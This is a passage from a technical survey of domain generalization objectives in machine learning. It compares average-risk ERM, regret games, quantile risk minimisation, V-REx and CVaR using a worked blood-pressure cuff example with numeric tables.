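The number of domains limits how accurately a developer can estimate the average risk. In their bounds, part of the estimation error shrinks only with the square root of the number of domains, however many examples each domain has. A developer with a million records from each of three hospitals knows the three values of s² almost exactly, but has only three draws from Q. The mean of three draws has a standard error of about 1.25, compared with a true mean of 1.65.

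Minimising the average risk is the same as ordinary learning on one large domain, the mixture of all the others, which Zhu and colleagues call the average domain. The best predictor for the mixture need not be linear, even if the best one for each hospital is. Suppose half of all hospitals have s² = 1, the other half have s² = 10, and all noise is normal. If a patient's cuff reading is close to what the salt intake suggests, the best prediction moves about halfway from the salt-based estimate to the reading. If the two are 6 units apart, the cuff is probably bad, and the best prediction moves only 18% of the way. So a flexible model trained on pooled data can learn to give less weight to implausible readings, and its mean risk is then lower than that of any linear predictor. It learns this only if some training hospitals have bad cuffs.

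The first experiment on flow cytometry suggested that pooling can be nearly as accurate as more elaborate methods. Blanchard and colleagues trained on blood samples from 10 people, with 1,000 cells from each, and tested on samples from 25 others. A single classifier trained on the pooled cells mislabelled 2.32% of the test cells. Their method, which adapts to the unlabelled cells of each new person, mislabelled 2.29%.

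### Unequal domain sizes

When domains differ in size, pooled ERM gives the larger ones more weight, so it doesn't estimate the average risk over domains. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of adverse events in intensive care, points out that weighting each record in inverse proportion to its hospital's share of the data restores that average. According to *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), the version of ERM in DomainBed, a widely used set of benchmarks, draws an equal number of examples from each domain at every training step. Two studies that report results for "ERM" may therefore have minimised different averages.

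Suppose a large hospital with good cuffs (s² = 0.5) supplies 9,000 records and a small one with poor cuffs (s² = 4) supplies 1,000.

| Training objective | Weight b on the cuff | Risk in the large hospital | Risk in the small hospital | Average per hospital | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every record counts equally | 0.70 | 0.42 | 2.15 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| Every hospital counts equally | 0.47 | 0.67 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

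Either objective can be right, depending on how errors cost the company money. If it pays for each misjudged patient, it should count records equally, provided that future hospitals will show the same link between hospital size and cuff quality, but if it loses a customer whenever a hospital is dissatisfied, it should count hospitals equally.

The two data models of Blanchard and colleagues differ on whether a domain's sample size can be related to its distribution. In their two-stage model the two are independent, so pooling all records estimates the right average in the long run, but inefficiently. With one hospital of 50,000 records and nine of 500, the pooled average is about as noisy an estimate of the mean over hospitals as the average of 1.2 equally large hospitals. Their more general model allows size and distribution to be related. Pooled ERM then converges to the average per record,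 which differs from the average per hospital however many hospitals join.

### A game against reweighted domains

A developer can have a reason to use ERM without assuming that domains are random draws. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, argue that the worst-case criterion protects against an opponent who rarely exists, since the next hospital, for example, is not chosen to maximise the predictor's error. They replace the single worst-case test with a game played over many rounds.

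The game has a fixed set of domains. In each round, the player chooses a predictor, and an adversary then chooses a test domain by mixing the fixed domains. The player incurs the predictor's risk on that mixture, learns the risk every other predictor would have had, and may change predictor for the next round. The score is the player's total risk minus the total risk of the best single predictor chosen with hindsight. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this score regret. This report uses the term cumulative regret because the score compares the player with one predictor for the whole sequence, whereas ordinary regret compares with the best predictor for each domain separately.

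A player using ERM in this game chooses, in each round, the predictor with the lowest total risk over all the domains so far. In the table, the adversary alternates between hospitals with s² = 2 and s² = 0.5. The best fixed weight for the four rounds is 0.62.

| Round | s² | Weight chosen by ERM | Risk paid by ERM | Risk of the best fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 (no data yet) | 2.00 | 1.05 |
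| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The cumulative regret is 1.13, and most of it comes from the first round. The minimax predictor for these two hospitals always uses b = 0.5. If every later hospital had s² = 0.5, the minimax predictor's risk would stay at 0.63 per round, while ERM's weight would approach 0.80 and its risk would approach 0.40.

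Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish two versions of the game. In interpolation, the adversary's mixing weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so the test domain is an ordinary mixture. In extrapolation, which follows a proposal in the work on risk extrapolation, the weights still sum to one but can be as low as −α. With α = 0.5, the adversary can weight one hospital's risk by 1.5 and the other's by −0.5. For the hospitals above, this gives risks like those of a hospital with s² = 2.75.

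For interpolation, ERM is provably minimax-optimal. Whatever the player does in round t, the adversary can add an amount of order 1/t to the cumulative regret, and these amounts sum to order log t. ERM's cumulative regret grows at the same rate, so no strategy can achieve a better rate. The proof requires strongly convex losses, meaning that the risk curves upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction. The result concerns only the rate, so another strategy could still have a smaller constant.

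Extrapolation is harder because subtracting one convex risk from another can give a non-convex function with several low points far apart. If the adversary can respond to each choice, no strategy can guarantee that the average regret per round goes to zero. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence beforehand, cumulative regret grows at least as fast as √T over T rounds. A noisy variant of ERM, which adds a random linear term before minimising, achieves this rate, but it must find the lowest point of a non-convex function. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping regret low in this game is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method.

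These results support the average criterion in two ways. If the domains are drawn at random from Q, a strategy whose cumulative regret grows slowly will eventually have an average loss per round no higher than that of the predictor with the lowest average risk. If the sequence of domains is so unfavourable that the causal predictor is best in hindsight, the strategy's average loss approaches the causal predictor's.

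But the adversary can only reweight the domains the game began with. To imitate a hospital with s² = 10.24, it would need α = 5.5, and that α would also allow combinations with negative variances, which no hospital has. It can't imitate some other shifts with any α. For example, the drug that lowers true pressure by 2 units, whatever the diet, changes the first term of the risk from 2(1 − b)² to 6(1 − b)², but this term stays at 2(1 − b)² in any combination whose weights sum to one.

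The player also learns the risk of every predictor after each round, which in practice requires labelled data from each new domain. A vendor that gets no labels back from its customers plays a single round. For that case, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that one more domain after t others adds regret of at least order 1/t, and that ERM achieves this rate. The adversary can still only choose mixtures of the original domains.

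They doubt their own model because ERM is optimal in their game and yet often fails on real shifts. They conclude that reweighting may describe new domains poorly, though it may suit shifts in the proportions of known groups. They also present the game as a supplement to the worst-case criterion, which they accept where even a tiny mistake is fatal.

### When one classifier is best in every domain

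Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, use a simpler observation to explain why predictors with all available features did better than causal ones in their experiments. Suppose all domains are positive reweightings of one another, meaning that multiplying the probability of each case in one domain by a positive factor and rescaling the total to one gives any other domain. Then, they write, the classifier with the lowest possible error in one domain also has the lowest possible error in every other.

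This is not true in general, but it is true if the factor depends only on the features x. The factor is then the same for every label at a given x, so it cancels, and the result is covariate shift. A change of diet is a reweighting of this kind in the blood-pressure model, because among patients with the same salt intake and the same cuff reading, true pressure has the same distribution before and after the change. The same argument covers squared error, because the average of Y given X does not change either.

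The observation can fail if the factor depends on the label. Suppose 30% of the patients with a certain test result at a general clinic have a disease, so the best classifier labels them healthy. At a specialist hospital, the ratio of ill to healthy patients is four times as high, but the test result is as common among ill patients as at the clinic, and likewise among healthy patients. The odds of disease for a patient with this result rise from 3:7 to 12:7, or a probability of 63%, so the best classifier labels the same patient ill.

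The cuffs are a counterexample too. With normal noise, every combination of salt, pressure and reading is possible in every hospital, so each hospital's distribution is a positive reweighting of every other's. Yet the best classifiers of whether true pressure is above average differ between hospitals. For a patient whose salt intake is 1 unit below average and whose reading is 1 unit above, the best estimate of true pressure is 0.6 above average in a hospital with s² = 0.5 and 0.67 below average in one with s² = 10.

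The observation therefore holds only if the factors depend on the features alone, or at least never change which label is more likely. The weaker condition is easy to meet when the features nearly determine the label. If 99% of the pictures that look a certain way show a dog, the best label changes only if the ratio of other animals to dogs grows more than 99-fold. Zhu and colleagues argue that standard image benchmarks meet this condition, because the same function of the picture gives the best label for both photographs and paintings. This may be why ERM performed as well as competing methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

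If one predictor has the lowest risk in every domain, it also has the lowest mean risk, maximum risk and risk quantile at every level, so it is the best choice under all three criteria. The developer then only has to find this predictor, which is why Nastl and Hardt recommend approximating the best predictor on all available features as closely as possible. They note that gradient boosting and random forests often come close on tables with relatively few features.

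Images are less favourable to ERM. Even if one classifier is best in every domain, ERM on a limited sample does little to favour it over one that classifies by the background, as in the cows and camels example.

Zhu and colleagues also measure how much pooling increases error when the best classifiers do differ, as with their two annotators. Suppose the annotators label equal numbers of sentences, and annotator A has a 90% chance of marking a particular sentence offensive while annotator B has a 20% chance. The average is 55%, so the best pooled rule predicts "offensive" and is wrong 45% of the time. A rule that uses the annotator's identity is wrong 15% of the time. Their theorem shows that the gap between these error rates is at most the probability that the two rules disagree, here 0.5. The gap is at least the same probability with each disagreement weighted by the margin, which is the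 difference between the chances of the two most likely labels. For annotator B the margin is 0.6, so the lower limit is 0.3, which equals the actual gap. The gap is zero if the pooled rule already gives the best label for every annotator, and ERM is then sufficient. Otherwise ERM is still the right method for a single fixed rule.

### An even error or a lower total

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, want a predictor with tolerable error in nearly every domain, and they show by example that ERM may not provide one. In their example, one classifier is wrong on 30% of cases in every domain, while another makes no errors in half of the domains and is wrong on 50% of cases in the other half. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

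| Classifier | Average error | Largest error | Largest regret | Average of the squared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Uneven | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Dwork and colleagues count this as a failure of ERM. On a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, an error of 50% is no better than tossing a coin, so the product is useless to half of the customers. Their worst-case version of ERM selects the steady classifier. Minimax regret, however, selects the uneven classifier, as ERM does, because the steady one is 0.30 worse than necessary in the good domains and the uneven one is only 0.20 worse in the bad ones.

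A supporter of the average can reply that ERM has chosen correctly if only the total number of errors matters. In 100 hospitals with 1,000 patients each, the steady classifier makes 30,000 errors and the uneven one 25,000, so choosing the steady classifier means accepting 5,000 extra errors to spread errors more evenly across hospitals. Patients who don't know which hospital will treat them would also prefer the uneven classifier, since it gives them a lower chance of a wrong result.

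The reply assumes that an error does the same harm wherever it occurs. If a hospital abandons any tool that is wrong more than 40% of the time, or if several errors in one place do more harm than the same number spread out, the total is the wrong measure. The owner can still use an average, but of a measure of harm that rises faster than the error rate. Averaging the squares of the error rates, for example, favours the steady classifier.

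The type of loss also matters, because one very bad domain can dominate the mean under squared error. If very poor cuffs are common enough that the mean of s² is infinite, every predictor that uses the cuff has infinite mean risk, and the average criterion selects the causal predictor, as the worst-case criterion does. With classification error, which cannot exceed 1, domains that make up 1% of the total add at most 0.01 to the average.

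## The case for minimising a quantile of the risk

A few hospitals with very bad cuffs can determine which predictor a developer chooses under both the worst-case and average criteria. Eastwood and colleagues propose a criterion that leaves out a chosen fraction of domains. At a level of 90%, the developer chooses the predictor with the lowest limit on risk that holds in 90% of domains. In the cuff example, that predictor gives the reading a weight of 0.36, compared with 0.55 for the average-tuned predictor and 0 for the causal one.

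### Probable shifts

Eastwood and colleagues argue, as others have, that minimising the average risk neglects bad domains and that minimising the worst-case risk is too conservative. They also object to restricting the type of shift, as most earlier methods do, for example by assuming that the mechanism of Y never changes. Developers often don't know what causes the shifts, so they can't justify or test such an assumption.

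The case for minimising a quantile of the risk assumes that training and test domains are independent draws from the same meta-distribution Q, so the differences between training domains show which differences are probable elsewhere. If a developer picks 100 hospitals at random and none of them has a cuff that reads 100 units too high, then such cuffs are probably in use at fewer than 3% of hospitals. The developer doesn't need to know why cuffs differ. But the inference depends on random sampling, and it doesn't cover kinds of cuff introduced later.

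Other fields have replaced worst-case guarantees with probable ones in the same way. Control engineers sometimes design a system to work with high probability over random disturbances, because a design that withstands every disturbance may be too cautious or too hard to compute. Smoothed analysis does something similar for algorithms, and its best-known result explains why the simplex method for linear programming is usually fast even though some inputs make it very slow. In finance, the α-quantile of a portfolio's loss is called its value-at-risk at level α. If a bank's daily value-at-risk is $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on about one day in 100.

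### The quantile problem

Eastwood and colleagues first write the criterion as a problem with a constraint:

choose f and t to minimise t, subject to Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α, with e drawn from Q.

The constraint requires the risk to be at most t in at least a fraction α of domains. For a fixed predictor, the smallest t that meets the constraint is the α-quantile of its risk distribution. The problem is therefore the same as choosing the predictor with the smallest α-quantile, which is how the criterion was defined earlier. The goal is called probable domain generalization, and minimising the α-quantile is called quantile risk minimisation (QRM).

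At α = 1 the limit has to hold with probability one, so the problem is the same as minimising the worst-case risk, except that it ignores domains to which Q gives zero probability. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this exception makes no difference if the set of domains is discrete and each has a positive probability, or if the risk varies continuously from one domain to the next and Q gives some probability to every small neighbourhood. An example of the second case is a set of domains that differ in the angle by which a camera rotates the picture.

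At α = 0.5 the developer minimises the median risk. This gives the same predictor as the average criterion if the mean and median of the risk are equal for every predictor. They differ in the cuff example, where the mean of s² is well above its median.

The example is easy to solve at any level. The risk 2(1 − b)² + b²s² rises with s², so the hospital at the α-quantile of the risk is also the one at the α-quantile of s². If q is that quantile, the developer minimises 2(1 − b)² + b²q, and the solution is

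b = 2/(2 + q).

The quantile q is 1 at the 50% level, 3.60 at 90% and 10.24 at 99%.

| Predictor | Weight b on the cuff | Median risk | 90% quantile of risk | 99% quantile of risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 4.77 | 0.95 |
| Average-tuned | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 3.49 | 0.90 |
| QRM, α = 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 2.13 | 1.04 |
| QRM, α = 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
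| Causal | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The average-tuned predictor is the QRM predictor for α = 0.69, because 69% of hospitals have an s² below the mean. Raising α to 0.9 increases the mean risk by 0.13 and lowers the 99% quantile from 3.49 to 2.13. The predictor for α = 0.99 has a lower risk than the causal predictor in 99.9% of hospitals.

A minimax developer who assumes that s² is at most 1, 3.60 or 10.24 would choose the same weights. The minimax developer has to set this limit by judging how bad cuffs can get, while the QRM developer picks a probability and calculates the limit from the distribution of s².

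A quantile of the risk also does not depend on how large the risks above it are. Suppose 1% of hospitals have broken cuffs with an enormous error variance. Minimising the average risk then reduces the weight on the cuff almost to zero, even at the other hospitals, but the QRM predictor for α = 0.9 hardly changes. Whether this is an advantage depends on how much harm the software can do at the hospitals with broken cuffs, which the quantile criterion does not limit.

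Like the average, the quantile depends on getting the spread of Q right. If the logarithm of s² has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the 90% quantile of s² is 12.98. The predictor with b = 0.36 then has a 90% quantile risk of 2.48, worse than the causal predictor's 2.

### Empirical quantile risk minimisation

In practice the developer doesn't know Q and has only the risks in m training domains. Empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM), the algorithm that Eastwood and colleagues propose, estimates the risk distribution afresh at every training step:

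1. Compute the predictor's average loss in each training domain. Call these risks R_1 to R_m.
2. Replace each risk with a bell curve of width h centred on it, and average the m curves. This is a kernel density estimate of the risk distribution.
3. Find the value below which a fraction α of the estimate lies. The estimated share of domains with risk at most x is the average of Φ((x − R_i)/h) over the training domains, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. No formula inverts this average, so the program narrows down the answer by repeatedly halving an interval.
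4. Adjust the predictor's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this value.

The default width is h = (4/(3m))^0.2 · σ̂, where m is the number of training domains and σ̂ is the standard deviation of the training risks. With three domains h is 0.85σ̂, and with 100 it is 0.42σ̂. In the experiments, training usually began with ERM, then switched to the quantile objective with a lower learning rate, which seemed to make training more stable.

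The smoothing in step 2 lets the estimated quantile exceed the largest training risk. Take the three training hospitals from before, with s² of 0.5, 1 and 2. Without smoothing, every quantile above the two-thirds level is the largest of the three risks, so EQRM would give the same predictor as Group DRO, with b = 0.5. With smoothing, the bell curves give some probability to higher risks. At α = 0.99 the estimated quantile corresponds to a hospital with s² = 3.22, noisier than any in the training data, and b falls to 0.38.

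Smoothing also explains what happens when α is close to 1. Let z be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α, which is 1.28 for α = 0.9 and 2.33 for α = 0.99. The estimated quantile is at least

(smallest training risk) + z·h.

As α approaches 1, z grows without limit. Since h is proportional to the spread of the training risks, the estimated quantile of any predictor with unequal risks also grows without limit. A predictor with the same risk in every domain has h = 0, so its estimated quantile equals that risk. The causal predictor has a risk of 2 in every hospital, so the EQRM solution has an estimated quantile of at most 2. Risks cannot be negative, so the solution's width h is at most 2/z, which goes to zero. In the limit, EQRM therefore finds a predictor with equal training risks, and Eastwood and colleagues prove that its risk is no higher than that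 of any other such predictor. They call it a minimal invariant-risk predictor.

The proof requires that the width h shrink to zero only if the spread does too. Another common choice of h, Silverman's rule, uses the interquartile range when that is small. If most training hospitals have the same risk and one has a much higher risk, the interquartile range is zero, so h is zero and there is no smoothing. Eastwood and colleagues nevertheless found that Silverman's rule generally worked very well. They recommend the default rule for developers who want the causal predictor.

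### The normal version and V-REx

If the developer fits a single normal distribution to the training risks in place of the kernel estimate, the quantile has a formula:

μ̂ + z·σ̂,

where μ̂ is the mean of the training risks. At α = 0.5, z is zero and the method is ERM, with every domain counting equally. Higher levels add a penalty for differences between domains.

The gradient of this formula is a weighted sum of the gradients in the individual domains, and some of the weights can be negative. For the three hospitals at α = 0.99, the weights are −0.68 for the hospital with s² = 0.5, 0.08 for the one with s² = 1, and 1.60 for the one with s² = 2. The first weight is negative whenever α is above about 0.78. At α = 0.99, each training step moves the predictor as if it were learning from a fourth hospital with s² = −0.68·0.5 + 0.08·1 + 1.60·2, or about 2.94. Rosenfeld and colleagues also let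 the adversary choose negative weights in the extrapolation version of their game.

V-REx penalises the variance of the risks where this formula penalises the standard deviation. In the form given earlier, it minimises μ̂ + β·σ̂². Eastwood and colleagues relate the two methods by equating their objectives for a fixed predictor, which gives β = z/σ̂. (Their formula has an extra factor of m because they write V-REx with the sum of the risks.) But two objectives can have the same value at one predictor and still have their minima elsewhere. For the minima to coincide, the slopes must match, which requires half as large a value:

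β = z/(2σ̂), with σ̂ measured at the solution.

In the example, the normal version at α = 0.9 gives b = 0.48, where σ̂ is 0.178. V-REx gives the same weight with β = 3.6, while β = z/σ̂ = 7.2 gives 0.43. (These figures use a variance that divides by m − 1. Dividing by m, as the earlier V-REx figures do, makes each β 1.5 times as large.)

Since σ̂ differs between predictors, no single β corresponds to a given α across tasks, which is an argument for using α. If a developer changes the units so that every squared error is 100 times as large, α keeps its meaning, but β has to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) had already slightly changed V-REx's penalty because they thought the original lacked a theoretical justification, and they derived a way to choose its weight.

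Both methods push the training risks towards equality. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* proves that the V-REx objective goes to infinity with β unless all the training risks are equal. If two risks differ by ε, at least one of them is ε/2 or more from the mean, so the variance is positive and the penalty grows with β.

### When the limit is the causal predictor

Equal training risks don't by themselves make a predictor causal. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the causal predictor is the only minimal invariant-risk predictor under five assumptions:

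1. The target is a linear function of observed features plus noise, Y = β·X + N.
2. The developer considers only linear predictors.
3. The loss is squared error.
4. The causal predictor has the same risk in every domain, so the noise in Y has the same variance everywhere.
5. The training domains differ enough to rule out every other candidate.

The fifth assumption is a condition on a system of equations. Let d be the causal coefficients minus the predictor's coefficients. In domain e, the predictor's risk minus the causal predictor's is

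E_e[(d·X)²] + 2·E_e[(d·X)·N].

The first term is never negative. The second can be negative if some feature carries information about the noise, as the cuff reading does. The assumption is that d must be zero if this difference is the same in every training domain and is not above zero. A nonzero d that met these conditions would give a predictor that is at least as accurate as the causal predictor and whose risk is as even across the training domains.

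In the cuff example, two hospitals with different s² are enough, because then only b = 0 gives equal risks. If both hospitals have s² = 1, EQRM chooses b = 0.67 at every quantile level, so it keeps the cuff reading, as the other invariance-based methods do.

Differences in diet do not help either. If only the variance of salt intake differs between hospitals, every predictor whose two weights sum to one has the same risk in every hospital, and the best of them again has b = 2/(2 + s²), or 0.67 for s² = 1. Eastwood and colleagues use the same risk formula but write that the solution is the causal predictor if the cuff error is larger than the noise in Y, and the cuff reading alone if it is smaller. The formula's minimum lies between those two predictors.

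Some variation between cuffs is also not enough. Suppose that half of the hospitals have accurate cuffs with s² = 1, and that the cuffs in the other half double every deviation from the average. A predictor with a weight of 3/7 on both salt and the reading has a risk of 6/7 in both groups, well below 2. A third group with a different scale would rule it out. Eastwood and colleagues show that, in addition to the baseline, two altered domains per feature are enough for changes of scale, and one is enough for a shift of the average or a change in the noise variance.

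Earlier theorems required an intervention on every feature, and the theorem for risk extrapolation required three on each. This theorem requires interventions only on the effects of Y. The other features need only vary and not be perfectly correlated with one another. A developer who knows that blood pressure does not affect how much salt patients eat therefore needs data from hospitals with different cuffs, but diets need not differ between hospitals.

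#### Unequal noise

The fourth assumption is the most likely to fail for hospitals. For example, a hospital whose patients vary more in age has a larger variance of N_Y, so the causal predictor has a higher risk there.

If only the variance of N_Y differs between hospitals, the only predictor with equal risks is b = 1, which repeats the cuff reading and ignores salt. As α approaches 1, EQRM therefore approaches this predictor, the opposite extreme from the causal one, and its risk at a later hospital with bad cuffs can be arbitrarily large. If the cuff errors also differ between hospitals, generally no predictor has equal risks, and the proof does not apply.

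Eastwood and colleagues describe this case themselves and argue that the outcome is right if the goal is steady performance. If the cuffs have s² = 1 everywhere and the variance of N_Y is 20 in a new hospital, the causal predictor has a risk of 20 there and the cuff reading has a risk of 1. IRM selects for equal coefficients, so it would still choose the causal predictor. IRM's condition therefore suits a developer who wants to know what causes high blood pressure, while equal risks suit one who wants a stable error rate and expects the noise in Y to vary more than the noise in its effects.

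### The assumed tail

The argument for EQRM is that training domains show which shifts are probable. This is plausible for moderate quantile levels, since a developer with 100 hospitals can see roughly where the 90% quantile lies. For levels beyond the data, the estimate depends on the tail shape the developer assumes. Eastwood and colleagues note that different rules for the width h amount to different assumptions about how heavy the tail is.

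The table shows how much this matters. The training data are always the three hospitals with s² of 0.5, 1 and 2. The first column of results uses the true distribution of s², and the others use the normal fit, the kernel estimate with the default width, and a log-normal distribution fitted to the three values of s². Each cell gives the estimated quantile of s², then the weight b.

| Level α | True distribution | Normal fit | Kernel estimate | Log-normal fit |
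|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, b = 0.67 | 1.17, b = 0.63 | 1.13, b = 0.64 | 1.00, b = 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 3.60, b = 0.36 | 2.15, b = 0.48 | 2.38, b = 0.46 | 2.43, b = 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 10.24, b = 0.16 | 2.94, b = 0.40 | 3.22, b = 0.38 | 5.02, b = 0.29 |
| 0.999999 | 116, b = 0.02 | 4.80, b = 0.29 | 4.94, b = 0.29 | 27.0, b = 0.07 |

At the 90% level the three estimates are close, though all are too low because none of the three hospitals has bad cuffs. The estimates differ more at higher levels. A developer who uses the normal fit at α = 0.99 believes the predictor's risk limit holds in 99% of hospitals, but it holds in only 86%. The log-normal fit gives very different answers from the same data because it has a heavier tail, and three hospitals are too few to determine which shape is right.

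Suppose all three hospitals have good and nearly identical cuffs, with s² of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The normal fit gives b = 2/(2 + 1 + 0.1z). At α = 0.99 the weight is 0.62, a sensible choice if hospitals are this similar. At a level of one failure in a billion, it is 0.56. But z has no upper limit, so b still goes to zero as α approaches 1. If the three hospitals had exactly the same cuffs, b would be 0.67 at every level. The limit therefore depends only on whether the hospitals differ, not on how much.

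This also means that the algorithm doesn't always solve the problem it approximates. Suppose those three kinds of cuff are the only ones that exist. The exact quantile problem at α = 1 is then to minimise the largest of the three risks, which gives b = 0.65. EQRM instead goes to b = 0 as α approaches 1, even if the developer knows the three risks perfectly. The normal curve gives some probability to hospitals that have none under Q, so EQRM guards against them.

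A supporter can reply that the training domains still show that the cuffs vary and that the relation between salt and blood pressure does not, so it is a reasonable precaution to assume that the cuffs might vary much more elsewhere. But this is the argument for V-REx and the causal predictor, and it relies on a judgement about the size of future shifts that the data do not supply.

Eastwood and colleagues used levels of this kind on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads in testing. They had two training domains and varied α from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The program could not store numbers so close to 1, so it used an approximate formula for z, which gives values from about 14 to 45. Like earlier researchers, they chose the range by looking at results on the test domain. At these levels α works as a penalty weight, and two domains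 are too few to check whether it is also a probability. They concede that α has a precise meaning only with many independently sampled domains, and they prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and the number of examples in each increase.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) argues that how well V-REx extrapolates depends on the diversity of the training domains and on the probability that the developer assigns to each.

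### Other probabilistic formulations

Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes a chapter on quantile risk minimisation. Another chapter covers a similar compromise between average and worst-case performance for small perturbations of single inputs, such as slight changes to the pixels of a picture.

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, also want a guarantee that holds with high probability, but they apply it to the gap between training and test risk. They minimise the expected training risk, subject to the condition that the risks in the training and test domains differ by ε or more with probability at most δ. In the cuff example with many training hospitals, the gap for one new hospital is b² times the distance of its s² from the mean of 1.65. With δ = 0.1, the condition requires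 b to be at most 0.51 for ε = 0.5 and at most 0.23 for ε = 0.1. The causal predictor always meets the condition, however inaccurate it is.

They make a weaker assumption about domains. The test domains must be independent of the training domains and come from the same distribution, but the training domains may be related to one another, as hospitals with a common supplier are. Their method trains a network so that its gradients and internal representations have similar distributions in all training domains.

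Dong and colleagues also assume that a trained predictor will usually have a lower risk in its training domains than on average, because the developer fitted it to them. This is a problem for EQRM, which estimates the risk distribution from the same risks that it minimises. A network large enough to fit every training case has a risk near zero in every training hospital, so its estimated quantile is near zero at any α, whatever its risk would be in a new hospital. Risks in hospitals that the developer kept out of training would give a less biased estimate. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the risk distribution is useful for examining a predictor trained by any method, and held-out domains suit this purpose well.

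All these methods require the developer to choose the level before training. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) observes that a model's trainers and operators often belong to different institutions, so the trainer may not know how cautious the operator wants to be. Its method trains for a range of attitudes to risk at once, and the operator chooses one at deployment. In the cuff example, the vendor could supply the formula b = 2/(2 + q) with a table of quantiles, and a hospital with old equipment could choose a higher level than one with new equipment. For a neural network, this takes more computation than training for a single objective. The method also assumes that operators know their own attitude to risk, which the paper lists as a limitation because they may struggle to state it precisely.

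## Averaging over the tail and tilting the loss

The quantile criterion does not limit the risk in domains above the chosen level. Suppose a vendor tests two predictors in 100 hospitals and sorts each predictor's results from best to worst.

| Hospitals | Risk of predictor A | Risk of predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Next 40 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Next 9 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Worst 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
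| Mean of all 100 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 90% quantile | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the worst 10 | 1.64 | 4.60 |

The two predictors have the same mean risk and the same 90% quantile, but B has a risk of 4 or more in ten hospitals. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, objects to quantile limits because they allow a share of violations regardless of whether these are "merely inconvenience or a disaster". The mean risk over the worst ten hospitals, an example of conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), depends on how severe the violations are.

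### Conditional value-at-risk

CVaR at level α is the average risk over the worst fraction 1 − α of domains. It equals the mean risk (the average criterion) at α = 0 and approaches the largest risk (the worst-case criterion) as α approaches 1. The quantile similarly ranges from the median to the largest risk, but CVaR takes account of every domain in the tail.

CVaR is also called expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that the definition needs care when many outcomes have the same value. For predictor B, the correct calculation averages exactly the worst tenth of hospitals and gives 4.60. Averaging all domains whose risk is at least the α-quantile would include the 50 hospitals with a risk of 1.5 or more and give 2.12. If the boundary of the tail falls inside a domain, that domain counts in part. With three training hospitals and α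 = 0.5, the tail consists of one and a half hospitals, so the one with the highest risk gets a weight of 2/3 and the next gets 1/3.

Sorting the domains is awkward during training because their order can change whenever the predictor does. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoid this by turning CVaR into a minimisation over one extra number c:

CVaR_α(f) = min over c of { c + E[max(R_e(f) − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

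For predictor B at α = 0.9, the expression is 1 + 0.56/0.1 = 6.6 at c = 1, 1.5 + 0.31/0.1 = 4.6 at c = 1.5, and 5 + 0.05/0.1 = 5.5 at c = 5. Raising c slightly increases the first term and reduces the second in proportion to the share of domains with risk above c. The two effects cancel when that share is 1 − α, so the minimizing c is the α-quantile. The expression then equals the quantile plus the average excess over it in the tail, which is the average risk in the tail.

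The developer can minimise over c and the predictor's parameters together, which also gives the quantile. If the risk is convex in the parameters, the whole expression is convex too. When the losses are linear, the problem can be solved as a linear program, which makes many large calculations practical, according to *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. Only domains with risk above c affect the predictor's gradient, so with 100 training hospitals and α = 0.9, about ten hospitals determine each training step.

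CVaR is also a worst-case risk over a limited set of distributions. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, recall that it equals the largest average risk an adversary can produce by reweighting the original distribution without making any part of it more than 1/(1 − α) times as common. At α = 0.9, the adversary can make any type of hospital up to ten times as common as it is under Q. A developer who distrusts the estimated frequencies can therefore use CVaR to guard against underestimating them by up to that factor. Agarwal and Zhang's limit B, which they applied to single examples and to regret, has the same form.

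### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. In terms of losses, they are:

1. Monotonicity: if one loss is never higher than another, its measure is not higher either.
2. Translation: adding a constant to a loss adds the same constant to its measure.
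3. Homogeneity: multiplying a loss by a positive number multiplies its measure by the same number.
4. Sub-additivity: the measure of the sum of two losses is at most the sum of their measures.

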